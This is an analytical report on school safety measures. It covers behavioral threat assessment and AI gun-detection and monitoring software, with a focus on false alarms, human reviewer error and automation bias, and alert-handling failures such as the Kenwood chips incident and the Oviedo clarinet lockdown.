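Schools already had a method, called behavioral threat assessment, for deciding whether a student who makes a threat is dangerous. A team that usually includes an administrator, a mental health professional and a police officer looks into what the student did and why.

The method developed because profiles had failed. In 2002, the Secret Service and the Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks and found no accurate or useful profile of the attackers. Many had been bullied or depressed, but so have many students who never hurt anyone. The Secret Service recommended looking at a student's behavior instead and asking whether the student poses a threat, which is different from having made one. Most of the attackers had not directly threatened their targets beforehand.

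Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, led the development of the best-studied version, the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines. It has five steps:

1. The team interviews the student and witnesses and writes down the exact words and the circumstances.
2. It asks whether the threat is transient, such as a joke or a burst of anger that the student takes back. If so, an explanation or apology can end the case.
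3. If the threat is substantive, meaning that the student may intend to carry it out, the team protects the possible victims and contacts parents. A threat to start a fight is serious, and a threat to kill or use a weapon is very serious.
4. For a very serious threat, the team adds a mental health screening and a police investigation.
5. The team writes a safety plan, follows it up and changes it if needed.

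The Marana joke would probably have ended at the second step, since the student had deleted it and his mother could explain it.

Virginia requires its schools to assess threats, and the early results were reassuring. Students attempted to carry out 2.5% of the threats in a sample of 844 cases. In a statewide sample of 1,865 cases, the odds of an attempt were about 12 times as high for threats that teams had judged serious, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 30 times.

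Larger recent studies found more violence. Daviess (2026), in *BTAM*, reviewed two studies with thousands of cases each, in which about 10% of cases led to attempted violence. Few of these attempts resembled a school shooting. In one of the studies, adults or others averted 57 of 234 attempts. Of the 177 that went ahead, 102 caused no injury, 68 caused minor injuries and seven caused serious ones. About one in every 330 assessed cases therefore led to serious injury. In Florida, students carried out about 6% of the threats in more than 23,000 assessments, and fewer than 1% led to serious injury, according to the National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA).

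The teams' classifications help predict which students will attempt violence, but not reliably. In the two large studies, students attempted violence in about 30% of very serious cases and 7% to 8% of transient ones. The rates Daviess gives cast doubt on her conclusion that teams had correctly identified most of the students who went on to attempt violence. If every case fell into one of the three classes, most would have to be transient for the overall rate of attempts to be 10%, and more than half of the attempts would have followed a threat that the team had called transient. In 2013, a Colorado student killed another student and himself after a team had rated him a low-level risk.

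Assessment led to police action in only 1% to 1.8% of cases in two large studies. Suspension was more common, at 43% of assessed students in a Virginia study and 26% in a Florida one. In a randomized trial, schools that used the guidelines offered more counseling and gave fewer long suspensions than schools that did not. Most of this research comes from Cornell's own group, and *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* (Cornell and Maeng, 2020) discloses that he developed the guidelines. As with other prevention efforts, nobody knows how many of the assessed students would have attacked without the team's help.

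### Whether software helps these teams or swamps them

Threat assessment avoids much of Meehl and Rosen's base-rate problem because it starts with a student whose behavior has already worried someone. About one in ten of these students attempts some kind of violence, a far higher rate than among all students. Software that searches everyone's messages draws from a group with a much lower rate, so the results of threat assessment may not hold for it.

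In the large studies, a rating of "very serious" raised the chance of attempted violence from 10% to about 30%, nearly quadrupling the odds. If a team were equally good at recognizing planned attacks, the same rating would raise the chance that a Lawrence alert involved one from 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 3,000, so the team would still be wrong about almost every student it rated very serious.

The software could also greatly increase staff workload. Virginia schools assessed an average of 4.5 threats of self-harm each in 2017-18, nearly three-fifths of all threats assessed, according to the National Institute of Justice. That suggests seven or eight cases per school per year. Lawrence has about 20 schools, so its alerts came to about 60 per school. Even the roughly 400 alerts that staff did not dismiss came to about 20 per school, more than twice the Virginia estimate. A month after the software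 arrived, the superintendent apologized to staff who had been unprepared for the number of alerts, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*.

Better training and stricter settings can reduce that burden, and finding one message that nobody else has seen could justify many wasted hours. The software helps most when a student tells nobody but writes something on a school account, and adds little when a classmate has already told a teacher. A district could measure how much the software adds by recording who or what first brought each case to the team, whether the team already knew about the student, and how it classified the threat. After a year, the district could compare the software's referrals with those from students and teachers to see how many substantive threats the team would have missed without the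 software.

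## Adding human reviewers between the alarm and the response

When a camera system flags a possible gun, a human reviewer has to judge the object from a picture, without being able to search a bag or interview a student. The reviewer is often in another state and has only seconds to decide. Camera companies depend on these reviewers to filter out false alarms, because the software flags far more harmless objects than weapons.

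### Who looks at a flag

ZeroEyes staffs its operations center around the clock with military veterans and former police officers. According to ZeroEyes (2026), an analyst checks whether the object is a real firearm, how the person is behaving and who nearby could be in danger. The analyst also looks at other camera angles "if available". Once the analyst confirms a gun, sometimes within three to five seconds, the center calls 911 and the school's security staff at the same time. The company told Undark that its team sees no live camera feeds. When no other angle is available, the analyst therefore has only what the software sent.

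Omnilert's reviewers get more to look at. The company says each flag comes with a full still image, a magnified view of the suspected gun, a short video clip and the camera's location. Half of the agents at its monitoring service average six to seven years of experience, with backgrounds that include law enforcement, healthcare and the military. The company doesn't describe the other half. For customers who use their own reviewers, Omnilert's *Verification & Escalation* lists an option to send unverified flags straight to the customer's security center. A reviewer can confirm a flag and start the response with a single tap, according to Omnilert's *Real-Time Human Verification*.

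Baltimore County's own safety staff conduct a second review, in which they validate or cancel each alert, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). In the Kenwood case, two district safety officials and a police liaison looked at the image and canceled the alert within about two minutes, but police still came.

None of these descriptions gives the share of false flags that reviewers pass on or the share of real guns that they reject, the two numbers that determine how much a review helps.

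### What two reviews in a row can do

Suppose a district has 7,000 cameras, and each raises one false flag every 100 days. That makes 70 false flags a day, or 25,550 a year if the cameras run every day. Suppose also that five people a year show a real gun in view of a camera, and that the software flags 90% of them, an average of 4.5 a year. For a district the size of Baltimore County, five people a year falls between the middle and high estimates given earlier.

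The first reviewer forwards 4% of the false flags and 95% of the real ones. The 4% matches the filtering that Matthews reported for Baltimore County, but the 95% is a guess. A second reviewer then forwards 1% of the remaining false flags and 95% of the remaining real ones.

| Stage | False | Real | PPV | Share of visible guns still caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 25,550 | 4.5 | 0.02% | 90% |
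| After the first review | 1,022 | 4.3 | 0.4% | 86% |
| After the second review | 10 | 4.1 | 28% | 81% |

The PPV rises so fast because, by the odds form of Bayes' rule, each review multiplies the odds that a flag is real by the share of real flags it passes divided by the share of false flags it passes. The first reviewer passes 95% of real flags and 4% of false ones, which multiplies the odds by about 24. The second passes 95% and 1%, which multiplies them by 95. The odds start at about 1 to 5,700, improve to 1 to 240 after the first review and reach 1 to 2.5 after the second. To match the PPV after both reviews without any reviewers, the software could raise only about 11 false flags a year from all 7,000 cameras.

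The reviewers also reject some real detections. In this example, the software misses one visible gun every two years, and the two reviewers together reject almost as many. Overall sensitivity therefore falls from 90% to 81% (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95).

The reviewers' workload is small. The first reviewer needs about six minutes a day to check 70 flags at five seconds each. The second sees only about three alerts a day and could spend two minutes on each, or 34 hours a year. Vendors keep reviews short so that help arrives sooner, but a district of this size would have time for much longer reviews if it accepted the delay.

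### Why a second look at the same picture adds little

The table is based on the assumption that the second reviewer can easily recognize the first reviewer's mistakes. But the 1,022 false alerts that reach the second reviewer are the ones the first reviewer judged to be real. The first reviewer has already dismissed the obvious umbrellas, and the alerts that remain show objects that look like guns.

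If the second reviewer sees the same unclear image as the first and passes on 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, about 204 false alerts remain alongside four real ones. The PPV would then be 1.9% instead of 28%, and police would receive a false report of a gun roughly four times a week instead of less than once a month.

A careful reviewer could easily have a pass rate of 20%. If 200 of the 1,022 alerts show an object that looks exactly like a gun on that camera, anyone who judges by the image alone will pass those 200. A third reviewer with the same image would pass them too but reject a few more real guns, so the PPV would stay at about 1.9% and sensitivity would fall to 77%.

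One advantage of reviewers judging similarly is that a gun clear enough to convince the first will probably convince the second, who may therefore reject fewer than 5% of the real guns. Overall sensitivity would then be between 81% and 86%.

A second stage therefore needs information that the first stage didn't have. Live video may show a student opening the umbrella that triggered the alarm. A camera on the opposite wall may show that the "barrel" is the edge of a folder. Someone in the front office may be able to see the student, or may know that the drama club is rehearsing with props. These sources can also be wrong, but usually for different reasons than the original image, so they can catch errors that a second look at the image would repeat.

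### The clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School

On December 9, 2025, ZeroEyes sent police an alert about a man with a suspected weapon at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. He was wearing camouflage and holding the object "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). Police arrived within minutes, and the school went into lockdown. An officer searched classrooms but found no gunman and heard no commotion.

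Dispatchers then told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer found a boy with a clarinet in the band room, where students were hiding. According to News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*, the boy had dressed as a military character from the film *Red One*, in a tactical vest, for a Christmas-themed dress-up day. He said he hadn't realized he was holding the clarinet in a way that would set off an alert. Police took no further action.

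ZeroEyes says on one version of its website that human verification "ensures zero false positives", and on another only that it "minimizes" them. Only the second claim is accurate. In 2023, a high school in Clute, Texas, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes wrongly reported a person with a rifle.

ZeroEyes doesn't accept that the Oviedo alert was a mistake. "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," its co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post. He said the student appeared to be aiming the clarinet at a door, and that it was better to send police than not. The superintendent told a parent, Kylee Ciullo, that the system had worked as intended. The principal asked families to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. Ciullo also thought ZeroEyes had done its job. But people were joking that a tuba would shut down the school, and she blamed the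 district for never telling families about the costume.

Alaimo's defense of the decision is reasonable if the analyst had only that image and couldn't rule out a rifle. But the object was a clarinet, so any outcome table should count the alert as a false alarm. A company that leaves such cases out of its false alarm count will overstate its PPV.

The Washington Post reports that the dispatchers found the error by looking more closely at the flagged image, while News 6 reports that they reviewed the school's security cameras. If they looked at the same image, the analyst could have had the same doubt by looking longer. If they looked at other footage, they succeeded because they had new information. A call to the front office before the lockdown might also have worked, because staff there presumably knew students had come in costume.

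### Why reviewers agree with the software

Chad Marlow, who studies school security at the American Civil Liberties Union, told the Post that a reviewer will lean toward calling an object a weapon if a computer has identified a gun and seconds may matter. Alaimo said that customers would rather have the alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". The bias is therefore partly a deliberate choice of threshold. But people also defer to machines without meaning to, which psychologists call automation bias.

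The clearest estimate comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that seemed to come from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

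A smaller experiment is closer to the task of checking a false gun flag. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with the AI's marks and once without. The table covers the false positives, where the AI had marked something that was not an aneurysm:

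| Readers | Rated unremarkable without AI | Rated unremarkable with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

This gives some support for hiring veterans and former police officers, as some vendors do. But nine readers is a small group, and knowing guns well is a different skill from recognizing a clarinet in a grainy picture.

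People who check face-matching software show a similar pattern. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, had 94 people judge whether the two photographs in each of 192 pairs showed the same man. For three-quarters of the pairs, the participants also saw the answer from a real program that was right about 93% of the time. Seeing these answers made them more accurate overall. But when they believed the program was 95% accurate, their odds of answering correctly were 86% lower on pairs it got wrong than on pairs it got right. Part of that gap may exist because the pairs the program got wrong were harder. In every condition, fewer than half of the participants did better than the program alone.

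The AI was right most of the time in the mammogram and face-matching experiments, and wrong on about half of the scans in the aneurysm study. The first person to review gun flags sees thousands of false flags for each real one, so has little reason to trust the software. Automation bias may be a bigger danger at the second stage, where a principal or dispatcher receives an alert that professionals have already confirmed. ZeroEyes tells customers they can trust an alert to be "a real threat that requires a response", which gives them little reason to check it.

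### Why reviewers miss rare guns

The first reviewer is under pressure to dismiss flags, because almost all of them are false alarms. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had untrained volunteers look for tools in cluttered, simulated baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

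Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a study in which radiologists read a set of 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The researchers also slipped the same 100 cases into the hospital's normal work, where cancer was rare, over many months. The radiologists missed about 30% of these cancers during normal work, more than double their miss rate when they read the cases as a set.

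*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change, so the problem was mostly their threshold for reporting. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests that the true average effect is smaller than the published one.

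Most of those experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of images, and much rarer targets may be even harder to find. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search bags for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Real guns are rarer than that in the camera example, appearing in about 0.02% of flags.

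If the first reviewer in that example rejected 30% of the real guns instead of 5%, overall sensitivity would fall from 81% to 60%. The actual loss could well be smaller. Players and radiologists have to search a whole image, while the gun software has already marked the object, so a reviewer can't miss it by ending the search too early. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments that found the opposite bias. People sorted images one at a time without learning whether they were right, and as real examples became rarer, they began to count more borderline cases as real. A gun reviewer who never learns whether the flags were correct might likewise confirm more harmless objects as guns.

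### Planting test images

Airports deal with this problem by testing screeners while they work. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below the standard must take more training, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

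Becker and colleagues tested whether such images also improve attention. They asked 102 students to look for the letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback to 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and raised no more false alarms. In a second experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Reviewers who practice only on rifles may therefore improve little at spotting a half-hidden pistol.

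Other evidence is less favorable. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In a breast-screening experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieved.

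Planted images would be useful to a school district even if they didn't make reviewers more attentive, because they would help measure how often reviewers reject real guns. If the district in the example planted two gun images a day, it would have 730 results a year, enough to estimate a 95% pass rate to within about 1.6 percentage points. Getting as many results from real guns would take about 160 years. The planted images would also raise the share of flags that show a gun from 0.02% to almost 3%, which is within the range most laboratory studies covered.

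The test set should include clarinets, umbrellas and phones at awkward angles, because a reviewer who called everything a gun would get a perfect score on a test that showed only guns. The images should come from the school's own cameras, with the same poor lighting and long distances as the images flagged in real use. The system also has to intercept each test image after the reviewer's verdict, so that a correct answer doesn't send police to a school.

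### Second readers, feedback and an "uncertain" verdict

A blind second reader gives a verdict without seeing the first reader's. This keeps the second reader from deferring to the first, but doesn't make a blurred image clearer. The evidence for having two people search is mixed. Pairs did no better in Wolfe's 2007 experiments, but Becker and colleagues cite a later study in which double reading reduced the rare-target effect.

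The benefit also depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. Suppose both see all 25,550 false flags in the example, and each independently passes 4% of the false flags and 95% of the real ones. If an alert requires both of them to say "gun", about 41 false alerts a year get through and overall sensitivity is 81%. If one vote is enough, about 2,000 get through and sensitivity is almost 90%. A district could instead have someone call the school when the reviewers disagree.

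Feedback can make reviewers worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further toward answering "no target" when they learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing there. Summaries at the end of a block of trials had no reliable effect, although those results all came from one publication. Feedback that emphasizes misses pushes people the other way. In one mammography experiment, exaggerated reports of misses made people too ready to report cancer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also supports this approach, but an employer can't reasonably lie to its reviewers about their record. A weekly summary of the planted guns they missed would emphasize misses honestly.

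A general warning that AI makes mistakes seems to do little on its own. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples of light and dark cells. On the samples where the simulated AI gave wrong advice, warned participants made errors 32% of the time, compared with 35% for unwarned participants and 4% for those who worked without the AI. The warning made more difference in the second phase, when the error rate was 15% with the warning and 24% without it.

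A specific figure may work better. Kokje and colleagues told participants that a face-matching program was 95% accurate for some pairs and 70% accurate for others, although it was the same program. When the program was wrong, participants' odds of overruling it were about 44% higher if they had been given the lower figure. They also rejected slightly more of its correct verdicts when given that figure. In the camera example, a district could honestly tell its second reviewers that only about one in 240 of the alerts they receive is real.

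Reviewers should also be able to take back an answer. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people look for tools that appeared in 2% of displays. Those who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed 10% of the tools, while those who couldn't missed 31%. Many of the misses were slips by people who had seen the tool but answered too quickly. Participants averaged less than three seconds per display, which is close to ZeroEyes' fastest reviews. An undo button won't prevent every miss, since radiologists take much longer over each image and still overlook rare cancers. But letting a reviewer reopen a flag dismissed a moment earlier would cost a vendor very little.

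An "uncertain" verdict gives reviewers an alternative to guessing, though the evidence for it is indirect. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first picked the most suspicious item in a display and then decided whether it was a target. They still missed rare targets at the yes-or-no decision. An "uncertain" verdict would postpone that decision until someone has more information. Reviewers could overuse it to avoid responsibility, so a district should track how often each reviewer chooses it.

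In the example with shared error, this verdict is most needed for the 204 false alerts that both reviewers mistook for real threats. At 50 cameras per school, the district has 140 schools, so calling about each of these alerts would mean roughly one or two calls per school per year. If the calls cleared 95% of them, about 10 false alerts a year would reach the police. The district would have to decide in advance how long a reviewer should wait for an answer and what to do if nobody at the school picks up.

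## Deciding who is told and when police are sent

When a reviewer rejects a false alarm, everyone who saw the alarm needs to know. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, the principal missed the cancellation, and armed police came.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside the school with three friends, eating chips after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools published this timeline eight days later:

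| Time | What happened | Minutes since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's system sends the district an alert | 0 |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it | 1 to 2 |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct because it is after hours | 13 |
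| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | 19 |

Griffin (2025) reports in *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* that by then Allen had finished the chips and put the bag in his pocket. Police handcuffed and searched him and found only the bag.

This route would also have worked poorly if there had been a real gun. If the reviewers had confirmed a gun at 7:06 and called the police themselves, officers with the same six-minute response time would have reached the school at about 7:12, 11 minutes sooner. A person with a gun could have walked almost a mile in the 19 minutes it took officers to arrive.

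### How a canceled alert led to a police response

Fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to state inspector general findings reported in The Banner. Three people reviewed the alert, so at least 12 of the recipients were told of a possible gunman but had no part in deciding whether the threat was real. A principal can hardly treat such a notification as "for awareness", the purpose the district gives, because students could die if the gun is real and the principal does nothing.

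The wide distribution was deliberate. In 2023, April Lewis, who led the district's Office of School Safety, said alerts would go to administrators, school resource officers and county police. "Seconds matter," she said, according to WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023).

Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told Griffin, "Principals are not security experts." His team usually sends the principal a picture of the student and asks who it is, so the principal helps identify the student but doesn't have to judge the threat. The drawbacks are that a principal may learn of a real gun a little later and that someone on the security team always has to be available. Baltimore County's spokesperson pointed out that her district is much larger.

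The cancellation at Kenwood was also easy to miss. The principal, Kate Smith, opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to zoom in. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation text. Smith said she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and heard from police that they had cleared the grounds.

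A cancellation should change the alert itself. Anyone who opens the link after 7:06 should see "CANCELED" across the image, with the time and the name of the person who canceled the alert. The system should also require each recipient to acknowledge the cancellation, and a staff member should phone anyone who has opened the alert but not acknowledged that it was canceled. Matthews reports that Omnilert's notifications can include the alert's status, so the company may already have much of what it needs to make these changes.

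In Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Four Black teenagers deserved safety… They were met with guns*, the students' lawyers describe another weak point. According to the complaint, Smith sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether the alert was still active, and the officer forwarded it to county police. A screenshot doesn't update when someone cancels the alert. If every alert image showed the time, the word "unconfirmed" and a phone number for checking the current status, any copy would show them too.

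The last failure was in the report the arriving officers received, which described "a suspicious person with a weapon". As the district summarizes it, the report left out that the claim of a weapon came from detection software, that the image was 13 minutes old and that the district's reviewers had found no gun. One of those reviewers worked with the police department, but the responding officers had not seen the cancellation.

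The rule for principals may not have been clear either. Griffin wrote, apparently relying on the district's spokesperson, that Smith followed protocol by alerting the resource officer. Within days, a spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the district expects administrators to work directly with central security staff. Smith did try to contact safety staff, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether this was before or after alerting the officer. If principals are required to call the security office, the protocol also has to cover what they should do if nobody answers.

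### The inspector general's findings and the district's changes

The inspector general's investigators heard that administrators were trained in person before the system went live, but the district could not produce attendance logs. The district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had not trained anyone individually.

The office also found that the software "did not show any bias", because it looks at objects and does not consider race or gender. That describes how the software is meant to work. Finding out whether it makes more mistakes about Black students would require comparing its errors across many alerts. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. He also questioned whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white, which a study of the software could not answer.

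The Banner reports three recommendations:

- The district should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees them in the same format.
- Executive staff and county police should train on the alert protocols twice a year.

The district said it would adopt them. It retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025 and reminded resource officers of the after-hours procedure. Administrators with a concern about an alert are now supposed to contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools.

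Moving alerts to the app is probably the most useful of these changes, if the app shows a cancellation clearly. Training helps less, because it relies on a frightened person remembering a rule months later. Showing cancellations to police dispatchers could have stopped the Kenwood response even if everyone else had made the same mistakes, but none of the reported changes would do this.

### The Parkville search

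The false alarm at Parkville High School on November 7, 2025, came two days after a staff meeting on safety. Police searched the school that evening, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The AI Incident Database's *Parkville High School* entry says students waited in a supervised area during the search.

Neither account explains what the software had flagged or who confirmed it. If the district's safety office validated the alert, as its protocol required, everyone may have followed the procedure and still sent police to a false alarm. In that case, checking another camera angle or calling an adult in the building might have helped, but better cancellation messages would not have, because nobody would have canceled the alert.

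Parkville has also had a case involving a real gun. Particle.news's undated *Parkville High Lockdown Lifted After Student Arrested, Gun Recovered* reports that staff looking into a smell of marijuana suspected that a student was carrying a weapon. Administrators immediately alerted the resource officer, and the school locked down at around 11:30 a.m. The student fled during the lockdown, but the officer caught him off campus, and a search turned up a handgun. The lockdown ended at 11:45. Because staff suspected a particular student, the officer knew whom to look for.

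### Allen v. Omnilert

On November 17, 2026, Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. They allege that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures to keep a false alert from bringing armed police, and that Omnilert was negligent.

According to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), the complaint describes at least six police cars and eight officers, several with guns drawn. Officers allegedly ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their backpacks. One officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert." Another told them, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." County Councilman Julian Jones, a former fire chief, had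 raised the same danger a year earlier, asking what could have happened if Allen had panicked and run, or if a nearby car had backfired.

The court has not ruled on any of this. The accounts agree on some points and conflict on others:

| Point | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers canceled the alert within two minutes | The district and the students |
| The principal overlooked the cancellation | The inspector general, based partly on the principal's own account |
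| The principal sent a screenshot, which the resource officer forwarded | The students' complaint |
| Officers handcuffed and searched all four boys | The students' complaint; police say officers responded "appropriately and proportionally" |
| The district lacked adequate procedures | The students' complaint; the district says it had protocols and that staff needed retraining |
| The technology worked as intended | The district and Omnilert |

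Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). Both statements can be true if the company designed the system to pass on anything that looks enough like a gun. Its spokesperson told Griffin that most people would still think the image looked like a gun. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. The company has declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

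The students want damages and a court order barring the county from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The district is standing by the system, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

### A response ladder

A district can decide before its first alert what evidence justifies each response. The ladder below starts with steps that take little effort and are easy to undo. The six- and 15-minute times come from Kenwood and Parkville, and the others are rough estimates. The "duty officer" is a trained member of the district's security staff who is on call whenever the software is running.

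| Step | Evidence that triggers it | Who decides | Time it costs | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a second view | Any alert | Duty officer | 15 to 60 seconds | Cancel the alert, with notice to everyone who received it |
| Send staff to look | The second view is unclear or missing, and nobody is behaving threateningly | Duty officer, by phone with an adult at the school | 1 to 3 minutes | Tell the adult to stop and record what the object was |
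| Hold the outside doors | A possible gun outside the building, or an object still unexplained after the second view | Duty officer or principal | Seconds to start; classes continue | Unlock the doors and tell staff why |
| Lock down | A clear image of a gun, gunfire, or a person who has seen a gun | Duty officer, principal or any employee who sees the danger | Seconds to start; 15 minutes or more to end | Police or administrators release the rooms after confirming that it is safe |
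| Dispatch police | The same evidence as for a lockdown, or an object that nobody can explain within a set time | Duty officer or principal; anyone who sees a gun can call 911 | About six minutes for officers to arrive | The duty officer tells the dispatcher, who makes sure each responding officer has heard |

The duty officer should be the only person who can cancel an alert or reopen a canceled one. A principal who thinks a cancellation was a mistake can call the officer and say why. This is a useful safeguard because the reviewers may have dismissed a real gun, and the principal may recognize something in the picture that they missed. A principal who sees an actual gun should never need permission to call 911. The Lawyers' Committee recommends a stricter rule, under which designated reviewers would have to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation, but that could cause a dangerous delay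 if one of them is unavailable.

Sending someone to look is the riskiest step for staff. In the previous section's camera example, about 2% of the alerts that two reviewers had not dismissed showed a real gun. A 1-in-50 chance of meeting an armed student is far too high a risk to ask a secretary to take. The duty officer should first phone an adult who can already see the person, such as a coach or a lunch monitor. If no such adult is available, someone can look through a window or from the far end of a hallway. Staff should be free to refuse, and nobody should go if the image clearly shows a gun.

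Locking the outside doors keeps a possible attacker out while lessons go on, but it can trap students outside with that person, so someone should watch the entrance and let students in. Omnilert's software can lock doors and notify police automatically. A district could reasonably let the software lock the doors after a reviewer confirms the image, but it should leave calling the police to a person, who can explain any doubts about the threat as well as describe it.

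That description matters because arriving officers may have no other information. A caller could say: "Camera software flagged a possible handgun at 7:04 outside the main entrance. The image is unclear, and nobody at the school has seen a gun. Four teenagers are sitting at a table. Please call me before officers approach." This takes about 15 seconds. Officers could start to discount calls that mention AI, so the caller should be just as specific when the evidence is strong, for example by saying that two cameras show a man carrying a rifle.

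The Lawyers' Committee proposes that the software automatically log each cancellation in the dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. Its lawyers represent the students, so it has an interest in portraying the existing procedure as inadequate. Still, the district's own timeline shows the gap that the proposal addresses. Until the two systems are connected, dispatchers can check an alert's status by phoning the duty officer.

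### Three cases

Suppose a camera shows a man outside the main entrance with a rifle across his chest, in good light. The duty officer should immediately lock the doors, order a lockdown and call 911, then check other cameras while officers are on the way. Nobody should go out to look. The rifle may be a replica, and the image may mislead even an experienced reviewer, as happened with the clarinet in Florida. So the duty officer should keep looking for evidence that the alarm is false and pass any to the dispatcher. A false alarm would mean an unnecessary lockdown, but waiting for certainty would be worse.

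In another case, a student is sitting at a lunch table with a dark object in one hand. The image is blurred, and the students nearby look relaxed. The duty officer replays the clip and opens the live feed, which may show the student taking a bite of something. If it doesn't, a call to the lunch monitor should identify the object within three minutes. If the object is still unexplained after the call, the duty officer can ask the resource officer to go and look, and can tell the dispatcher about it. A lockdown at the start would frighten hundreds of children over what is almost certainly a phone or a snack. But if the object is a gun, the student could start shooting during those three minutes.

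The third case is an alert at 7:04 p.m., when the front office is empty and the resource officer is off duty. The duty officer needs a list of the adults on site, such as coaches, custodians and the organizers of evening events. If no one is there and the live cameras show nothing clear, the duty officer can explain the doubts about the alert to police and ask them to send one officer to check from a distance. A lockdown is harder to run in the evening because people may be spread across fields and parking lots.

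At Kenwood, escalation would have stopped at the ladder's first step, at 7:06. The harder problem would have come at 7:17, when a worried principal was still looking at the picture. Under the ladder, the principal calls the duty officer and hears that the alert is closed. If nobody answers within a minute, the principal calls 911 and says that the alert came from software and may have been canceled. The dispatcher then checks the alert's status while officers drive to the school. Police responded in the evening at both Kenwood and Parkville, so a district should test its procedure in both evening and daytime drills.

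### When seconds count

Supporters of fast alerts have a strong argument that people could die while a reviewer spends two minutes checking an alert about a real rifle. The Antioch shooting was over in 17 seconds. Baltimore County's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, has defended Omnilert by saying that it helps officials respond within seconds.

Police could not have reached Antioch in 17 seconds under any procedure. In the first moments of an attack, only people already at the school can help, by locking doors, warning others and getting students out of sight. These are the steps to speed up when the evidence is clear. Police take minutes to arrive, so staff can check the alert while officers are on their way. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. The review that had cleared the alert took a third of that time.

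While the duty officer checks a second camera, someone else can therefore lock the outside doors, phone the school and send police toward the building. The police can wait nearby until the duty officer confirms or cancels the alert, unless they hear shots or learn of an attack.

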